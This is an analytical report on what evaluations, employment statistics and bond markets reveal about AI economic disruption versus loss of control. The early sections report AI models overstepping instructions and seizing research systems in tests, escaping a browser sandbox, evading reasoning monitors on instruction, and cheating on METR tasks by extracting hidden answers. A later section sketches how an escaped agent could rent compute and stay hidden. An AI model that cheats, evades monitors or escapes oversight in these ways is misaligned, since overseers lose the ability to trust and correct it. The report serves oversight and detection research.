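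AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, as people often assume, but it could also behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Realistic tests are also hard to build. AISI reports on its blog that an open-source agent in a sealed-off test environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of the staff, despite attempts to hide this. Simulation awareness can't explain all misbehaviour in tests, though, since agents in another AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

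Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to check whether it suspects it is being tested, but this method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that check their reasoning when testers instructed them to. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. The instructed evasion shows a capability rather than a tendency, but it weakens the evidence that Astra behaves better, because the monitors could have missed some violations.

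Some researchers try to combine these measurements into a single number. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. It reports overall scores from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level it considers substantial. Among the most capable models, the ranking did not depend on general ability alone. Two models could also reach similar totals for very different reasons, so the total is the least useful part of the result for diagnosing a problem. A skilled model with harmless aims calls for better security, while a less skilled one that keeps trying to avoid monitoring calls for a change in its training.

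### When cheating changes the score

A model's propensity to cheat can ruin a measurement of its capability. When METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in the usual way, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

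METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The numbers differ because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts long tasks ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives three successes in six attempts, or 50%, but leaves much less data. For Sol, this exclusion removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the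 interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

None of the three figures is a clean measure of ability. The figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. The figure of over 270 hours gives Sol full credit for finding loopholes. The lowest estimate is the best one for an employer to use, because a business gains nothing from a trick that satisfies an automatic marker. For someone worried about loss of control, the cheating itself is the more important finding, although an escaping system could also use the skill of finding loopholes.

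METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's conclusion seems reasonable, but its own measurement, which was supposed to inform that conclusion, contributed little to it.

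Cheating is also too common to be strong evidence that control is failing. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, with a rate of 12.6% for Sol. Firms use these same models every day for ordinary work. If every model cheats whether or not control is failing, cheating alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. How often a model cheats, how serious the breach is and whether the model hides it are more useful indicators.

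METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If the company's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is logical, but it means that neither a bad record nor a good one can put anyone at ease. Testing the monitoring separately with planted violations would solve this problem. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the question with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

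### How good the evidence is

Two laboratories can test the same model and rank it in opposite ways, so the quality of the tests matters as much as their results. Uuk and colleagues carried out the most systematic review of test quality. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system might need to seek power and resist correction. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 assessments.

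Three of the researchers independently rated each assessment for three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to, such as deception rather than memorised text. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They classed a study as "speculative" if it was insufficient on any of the three. If the ratings for a property were mostly cautious, they called it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the results supported it.

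| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter scoring | With more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting independently towards goals) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
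| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
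| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. The evidence is weakest on external validity, where no study earned the top rating. In the self-preservation studies, for example, researchers placed models in artificial crises and often hinted strongly at what was at stake. A model that resists shutdown in such a test might be trying to survive, or it might be playing the role the scenario seems to suggest. Strategic deception has the best support because several independent studies found it and the verdict holds under stricter scoring.

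Some of this weakness may be permanent, because the most realistic test of whether a model can replicate itself across the internet would be to let it try, and no responsible laboratory would do that. Uuk and colleagues therefore argue that regulators shouldn't demand the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for risks that are easier to test. That is fair, as long as regulators don't take the difficulty of testing for a danger as evidence that the danger is real.

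The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and at least one verdict looks out of date. It found situational awareness weakly implausible, largely because models failed a well-designed test of it. A year later, METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, so even a much stronger verdict would not apply to a society that slowly stops checking the work of obedient systems. The researchers acknowledge that their selection of studies probably favoured striking positive results, which makes their cautious verdict more credible for the systems it covers.

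### The thresholds developers have set

Leading developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, after tests in which the model broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI says its safeguards now have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Crossing this threshold therefore indicates a greater risk of both misuse and active loss of control, but not which is more likely.

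OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet this level, because it didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. Full automation still seemed some way off in October, when agents failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to OpenAI.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, judging by METR's report and the text of the policy. This is her reading, not a declaration by Anthropic. If "dramatic" means a doubling, METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to both sides. A threshold doesn't give a clear signal to act if the best available evidence can't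 show whether a company is above or below it.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, comes closest to addressing control directly. Its "instrumental reasoning" levels concern whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, hadn't reached these levels, but that model is now a year old.

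All of these thresholds concern what a model can do. Astra would meet OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity whether it overstepped its instructions in 29% of AISI's runs or in none. Capability thresholds make sense for deciding how securely to contain a model, since a dangerous ability needs guarding even in an obedient system. But a government that wanted to know whether people were losing control would also need a threshold for disobedience. It could base one on how often a model crosses an explicit boundary in tests by an outside body, counting attempts separately from successes so that failed attempts aren't mistaken for obedience.

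## Employment and output data

If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, employers would cut jobs while output held steady or grew, and the cuts would be deepest in occupations whose tasks AI can do. In an ordinary recession, output usually falls too. US data up to November 2026 don't show the AI pattern across the whole economy, although an early version of it may be present among young workers. None of these data can show whether anyone has lost control of an AI system.

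### The American job market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%, from 4.5% a year earlier, because the workforce is shrinking as more people retire and the government cracks down on immigration. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that economists estimate the country now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, down from over 150,000 in 2024. Weak job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is displacing workers.

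Citrini Research's memo describes a crisis scenario in which job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening. The actual figures for that month were 7.74 million openings and about 0.9 unemployed people per opening. The crisis has not begun by the date in the scenario, though it could still begin later.

AI is creating some jobs too. The Los Angeles Times credits the boom in AI investment with increasing blue-collar hiring. In November, factories added 13,000 jobs and construction firms added 8,000.

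### The 19% gap among young workers

National averages can hide large losses in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a group in records from the payroll provider ADP. They tracked the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the extent to which a language model could do an occupation's tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

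Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% is a gap between two groups of young people, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of jobs in any group. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

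The best evidence that AI is partly responsible is that experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in those occupations an unlikely explanation. The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users ask Claude to do a task for them (automation) or to help them with it. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age, and occupations where AI mostly helped people showed no similar decline.

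The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them, so it wouldn't show up in layoff figures. It probably wouldn't show up in unemployment benefit claims either. The Standard reported that new claims fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years just before the November jobs report, and in the same article described young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

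### Remote work, schooling and other explanations

The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is more likely than AI to have caused the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Managers may find it harder to train and supervise beginners they rarely see in person. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) suggests a third possible cause, that recent graduates learned less because of the pandemic.

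Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
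| All three | 8.0 |

Remote work accounts for little of the gap in these data. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that it accounted for much more, and nobody has fully explained the disagreement. Adjusting for education has the largest effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 19 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

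Whether to adjust for education is unclear, though. Language models are particularly strong on knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so employment in graduates' jobs may be weak because AI can do the work. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect it's supposed to isolate. If educated young workers are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller, adjusted figure is the better estimate.

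Deming is right about the timing, but this explains only part of the decline. During the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused them. The other 17 came afterwards and left exposed occupations well below their pre-pandemic position. Something lasting must have caused this later decline, and AI is one candidate.

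A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. Large firms are over-represented among ADP's clients. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Even so, the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

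Studies from other countries also disagree. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14% after late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports both results. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but that total employment did not differ significantly at firms using AI intensively.

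In Canada, by contrast, the youth hiring rate fell more in jobs with low AI exposure (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%), according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a similar argument for the United States, where unemployment has risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, as well as among graduates.

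AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and most workers haven't felt it.

Better data on which firms use AI would help, but the main official American series is not consistent over time. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when the Census Bureau began asking, which is a good reason to doubt that AI caused much of the weakness before then. The bureau later changed its question, so growth across the change is difficult to measure. Suppose 10% of firms use AI to make their products and another 8% use it only for office work. Changing the question from use in making products to any use would raise the reported rate from 10% to 18%, even if no firm had changed anything.

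### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Job losses are one possible sign that AI is transforming the economy, but economists have also proposed tests based on output and income. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether progress in computing and AI might cross a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He proposed six tests and concluded that such a singularity wasn't near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates three of them every month:

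| Nordhaus's test | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms can readily replace labour with capital | Not tracked, because estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because AI could push the ratio either way |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on one |
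| More productivity growth goes unrecorded in the national accounts | Not tracked, because regular estimates are hard to find |

Several of the other tests depend on the first. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to wages. If firms then use three times as much AI per hour of human work, their spending on AI rises by half relative to their wage bill (3 × ½ = 1.5), and capital's share of income rises. If they use only 1.5 times as much, relative spending falls by a quarter, and workers' share rises. Cheaper AI therefore shifts income away from workers only when firms can substitute it for labor easily enough.

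The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators, including electricity generation and interest rates. In July it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of a statistical model's predictions, and as mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th.

These ratings are weaker evidence than their labels suggest. The model assumes that each indicator's earlier trend stopped in 2010, so a share that has simply kept rising since then can count as strong evidence. Capital's share, which was rising long before ChatGPT, is an example. High ratings can also occur by chance. If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the 95th percentile would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

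Labour's share of income, roughly the mirror image of capital's, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this was the lowest since the series began in 1947. (It covers only businesses outside farming, so it isn't comparable with the figure of around 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use.)

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, but by only 2.1% over the full year. Annual growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Growth over the past year was therefore no faster than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release.

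The lab's indicator most relevant to control measures the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines could produce more machines without any paid human work. An AI system in charge of such a supply chain would no longer need people, which would make it far harder to stop. But the owners of a fully automated supply chain might still be able to shut it down, so a reading of 100% would show only that one obstacle to losing control was gone. For electronics, the indicator is flat or slightly falling.

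Governments can also set a policy to start automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. Under the Sahm rule, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the rule as an automatic trigger for payments to households. Unemployment is lower than it was a year ago, so the rule isn't close to being met. It would respond the same way to job losses from AI and from an ordinary recession, but that isn't a problem for income support, because people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause.

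### Why the same figures fit obedient and uncontrolled systems

In November, about 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, out of a labour force of 170.5 million. If firms replaced another 10 million workers with AI agents, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 9.9%. Managers might still direct the agents and be able to switch them off at any time. Or they might approve whatever the agents recommend, with no one still able to judge the recommendations or do without them, which would be a passive loss of control. Payroll records would be identical in both cases because they list who worked, for how long and at what wage, not whether anyone could stop the agents.

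Once 10 million people have lost their jobs, the same unemployment rate is equally likely under economic disruption and loss of control (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help distinguish them. If displacement itself erodes people's control, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, high unemployment is a reason to test whether institutions could still manage without their AI agents, but it doesn't show whether they could.

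An AI system could also escape control without noticeably changing any of these series. Suppose an agent evades its developer and rents 1,000 advanced chips at $3 an hour each, paying with money it earns from freelance programming. This costs about $26 million a year, less than a millionth of American GDP. Nobody loses a job, and the rent adds slightly to output. If the agent also hires 500 people who believe they work for an ordinary company, employment rises, but statisticians would not notice because the increase is less than a hundredth of a recent revision to a single month's figure.

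### Late and revised figures

By December, that revision had cut the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) attributes the change to additional reports from employers and recalculated seasonal adjustments.

Revisions to a whole year can be just as large. In February 2026, the estimate of jobs added in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Financial Mindset (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' latest monthly average implies about 116,000. A downward revision to jobs also raises measured productivity, because the same output is divided among fewer workers. The case for an AI productivity boom depended partly on the February revision, which Brynjolfsson used to argue that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average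 over the past decade.

Estimates of labour's share are no steadier. In August, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* then lowered the figure to 52.8%. In November, 53.0% became the new record low, so the bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards in the meantime. A government with an alarm threshold of 52.9% would have received an alert in August based on a figure that was later revised above the threshold.

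Delays in employment and output data are tolerable for tracking economic disruption, because it usually unfolds over months and a government can backdate payments to people who lost their jobs. But the data arrive too late to warn of an AI escape. In AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over the research systems. The interval between monthly jobs reports is more than 40 times as long.

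### Activity that nobody answers for

Economic data could help detect an escaped AI system if they recorded who was responsible for the activity. An obedient agent's computing, purchases and contracts all trace back to a person or firm that admits to running it and can stop it. An escaped agent needs these too, but there is no such person or firm. The useful measure would be the amount of computing, production or contracting by AI systems for which no accountable person or firm can be found.

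Computing power is the easiest of the three to check, because every AI system needs it and somebody has to supply it. A cloud company could pick accounts that run agents and ask each customer to confirm responsibility for the agents and pause them for a minute. The pause matters because someone can sign for agents without controlling them. The 500 employees in the example might include a director who signs every contract and mistakenly believes she is in charge.

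Suppose 100,000 accounts run agents. One belongs to an escaped system, 200 belong to criminals and the rest belong to ordinary customers. Suppose an escaped system fails the check 80% of the time, criminals fail 40% of the time, and ordinary customers, who sometimes forget old accounts, fail 1% of the time. An escaped system is then 80 times as likely to fail as an ordinary customer, but only twice as likely as a criminal. About 1,080 accounts would fail, and about 1,000 of those would be ordinary customers' forgotten accounts.

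The company could then suspend those accounts and watch whether the same work reappears under another name. A forgotten program almost never comes back. If the chance of reappearing is 70% for an escaped system, 35% for criminals and 0.1% for ordinary customers, the list shrinks to about 30 accounts, which investigators could examine individually. Nearly all would belong to criminals, so the check rules out ordinary business much better than it rules out misuse.

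Production would be harder for an escaped system to hide, since a factory or data centre needs land, deliveries and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare the power a site uses with what its registered operator says it does there. Contracts are probably the weakest of the three signs, because an AI system could use shell companies to conceal who is behind a deal, as criminals and tax evaders already do.

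Private companies already hold much of the raw information needed to look for AI agents without an owner. Cloud companies meter each customer's computing, electricity suppliers meter each site, and banks generally have to identify who owns an account. These records show who pays for a system, but not necessarily who can stop it. It is unclear whether anyone combines them to look for ownerless agents. None of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 indicators does so. The lab's monthly dashboard, described in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), tracks young workers' jobs.

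Even a complete register of owners would miss most passive loss of control. The bank that dismissed all its loan officers would pass the check, because a director would answer the call and pause the agents for a minute.

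## Financial markets

Economic statistics arrive weeks late, but bond and share prices change within seconds of news and reflect investors' expectations as well as past events. If investors foresaw a jobs crisis or an AI catastrophe, prices might move years before payroll data did. Trading software has also long acted faster than people can follow, so markets provide real cases of automated systems causing large losses.

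### The interest-rate argument

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected AI to soon cause either economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction would push up long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People save less if they expect to be much richer later, because they will need the money less. They also save less if they expect to die before they can spend their savings. In both cases borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, so rates rise.

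A standard equation covers both cases:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (how much people prefer having something now to having it next year), δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but writing it separately makes the difficulty clearer.

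Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. In ordinary times, with growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If investors expect growth of 10% and no extinction risk, the rate is 1 + 0 + 10 = 11%. If they expect growth of 2% and an 8% yearly risk of extinction, it is 1 + 8 + 2 = 11%. (With yearly compounding, the exact figures are 11.1% and 12.0%.) Someone who saw the rate rise from 3% to 11% could tell that investors expected a drastic change, but not whether they expected rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

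In the online post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put actual forecasts into a fuller model. They assumed a 2% annual chance of transformative AI until 2030, rising to 4% afterward. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never came. They then varied the probability that such an AI would be misaligned and cause extinction. Raising it from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

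The American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years. As of March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Interest rates are a noisy measure even of growth. In the paper's regressions across many countries, expected growth explains at most 27% of the variation in real rates and usually less than 10%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If AI mainly brings new kinds of goods, extra consumption might stay as valuable as ever, in which case faster growth wouldn't raise rates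 but extinction risk still would. A high rate would then point to extinction risk, whereas under the standard theory it could reflect either that or growth.

Growth and extinction also don't correspond exactly to economic disruption and loss of control. People could lose control of AI systems and still live comfortably for decades, in which case rates would follow growth. Disruption could even lower rates, because workers who fear for their jobs save more. The paper accounts for this with an extra term, which subtracts half of γ² times the variance of consumption growth. Suppose people expect average growth of 4%, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, because some will lose their jobs and others will get rich. With γ at 1, the term subtracts ½ × 0.2² = 2 points, and the rate is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3%. That is the same as in ordinary times, so a government watching only the rate would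 not detect the disruption.

A different kind of disruption could push interest rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca models an economy in which people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. People compete to build up wealth beforehand, so interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. A rate of 11% would therefore also be consistent with a widespread fear of being left with nothing in an automated economy.

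### Whether other prices could tell a boom from extinction

Share prices look promising as a way to tell a boom from a rising risk of extinction, because a boom should be good for companies and extinction would make their shares worthless. In the simplest valuation, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, which dividends are assumed to match. An interest rate of 11% could reflect either 10% growth or 2% growth with an 8% risk of extinction. In the first case, r − g is 1% and shares cost 100 times the dividend. In the second, r − g is 9% and they cost about 11 times the dividend.

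Whether share prices can distinguish a boom from extinction risk depends on γ. If γ is 2, the interest rate is 21% in the boom and 13% under extinction risk, but r − g is 11% in both cases, so shares cost about nine times the dividend either way. Looking at interest rates and share prices together would distinguish the two cases if economists agreed on γ, but their estimates are far apart. The paper's regressions suggest about 0.5, and a mortgage study it cites implies about 10.

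Chow and colleagues mention other problems with shares. The company that develops transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government might nationalise it. They conclude that land and commodity prices have similar weaknesses.

Saving rates don't distinguish the two cases either, since people should save less in both. There is decent evidence that life expectancy affects saving. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The evidence that the risk of a shared catastrophe affects saving is much weaker. The online post says Cold War studies found that people who feared nuclear war saved less, whereas the later paper says tentative evidence links the fear to more saving. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that enjoyable goods might jump in price if people expected AI to kill or disempower them. But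 those prices might also rise if people expected to be rich next year, since they too would want to enjoy themselves now.

Long-dated bonds can be slightly more informative. Suppose two government bonds mature on the same day in 20 years. One pays a fixed number of dollars and costs $60 today, and the other is protected against inflation and costs $75. If investors come to believe there is an extra 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, both bonds lose 10% of their value, falling to $54 and $67.50, and the ratio of their prices stays at 0.8. A change in the ratio therefore shows that something other than extinction risk has changed. The test still can't distinguish extinction from extreme abundance, because an extra dollar is worthless in either case.

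### Why a correct bet on extinction doesn't pay

Prices contain information because people who spot a mistake can profit from correcting it. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who expects transformative AI soon can bet against long-term government bonds. If rates rose by 3 percentage points, a bond fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value, and a trader who had bet $100 against it would make about $60. But the trader profits only if other investors come to share this view while the trader is still alive, so someone who correctly predicted that an AI system would kill everyone overnight would earn nothing.

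People who expect extinction can act on that belief by borrowing. If you think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and the interest rate is zero, you can borrow $10, spend it now and expect to repay only $5. This works even if the market never corrects itself, but only for people spending their own money on themselves. A pension fund can't pay out its members' savings early just because its managers think the members may not live to retire, and those managers keep their jobs by performing well in the futures where their clients survive.

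A commenter on the post objected more simply that traders probably haven't estimated the probability of transformative AI, so prices can't reveal an estimate. Another pointed out that no one at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. Others replied that the subject was too prominent, and the potential profit too large, for everyone to have ignored it.

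Low interest rates are weak evidence that AI is safe. They are somewhat better evidence that no boom is coming, because investors can more easily profit from a correct bet on a boom than from one on a catastrophe. For the same reason, a boom would be the likelier explanation if rates rose sharply.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how American government bond yields changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the interest rate an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures.

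Yields fell after good news about AI, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Chow and colleagues' view implies that they should have risen.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 trading days on either side, the figure was 13%. Correcting for picking the better of the two windows doubles the 4% to about 8%, so this part of the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

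Separating the releases by how forecasts changed gives better evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17. Chance would produce that result 0.7% of the time in the shorter window, or 1.4% after doubling. The result remains statistically significant when any single release is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three can make it insignificant. Seven of the 30 releases came after the paper's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), so they can't have shaped the original finding.

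Andrews and Farboodi then applied the ratio test to pairs of bonds that mature on the same date. The ratio moved at longer maturities, so a change in the chance of extinction or extreme abundance can't be the whole explanation.

In their simplest model, each release cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.098 points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. For the chance to fall that far, it must have started at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least a 59% chance over 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.6% rate at the end of 2022, which Chow and colleagues read as a sign that investors expected nothing of the kind. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives:

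- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more.
- AI may enrich people who are already wealthy, who save much of what they gain and so push rates down.
- AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) favour the third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If they were right, the price of insurance against an American government default should probably have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. The first explanation is the most relevant to economic disruption, since it would mean that yields fell partly because many people expected AI to reduce their income. However, nobody has shown that this is why yields fell.

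The results of a follow-up study by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), are similarly ambiguous. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields may have risen because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or because they worry about control, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

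Companies' spending suggests more optimism than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, are forecast to make roughly double that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain.

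Andrews and Farboodi's finding is reasonable evidence that investors take AI seriously, but it doesn't help distinguish economic disruption from loss of control. A regulator can't set a threshold on bond yields while economists still disagree about whether good news for AI should raise or lower them.

### The fall in software shares in early 2026

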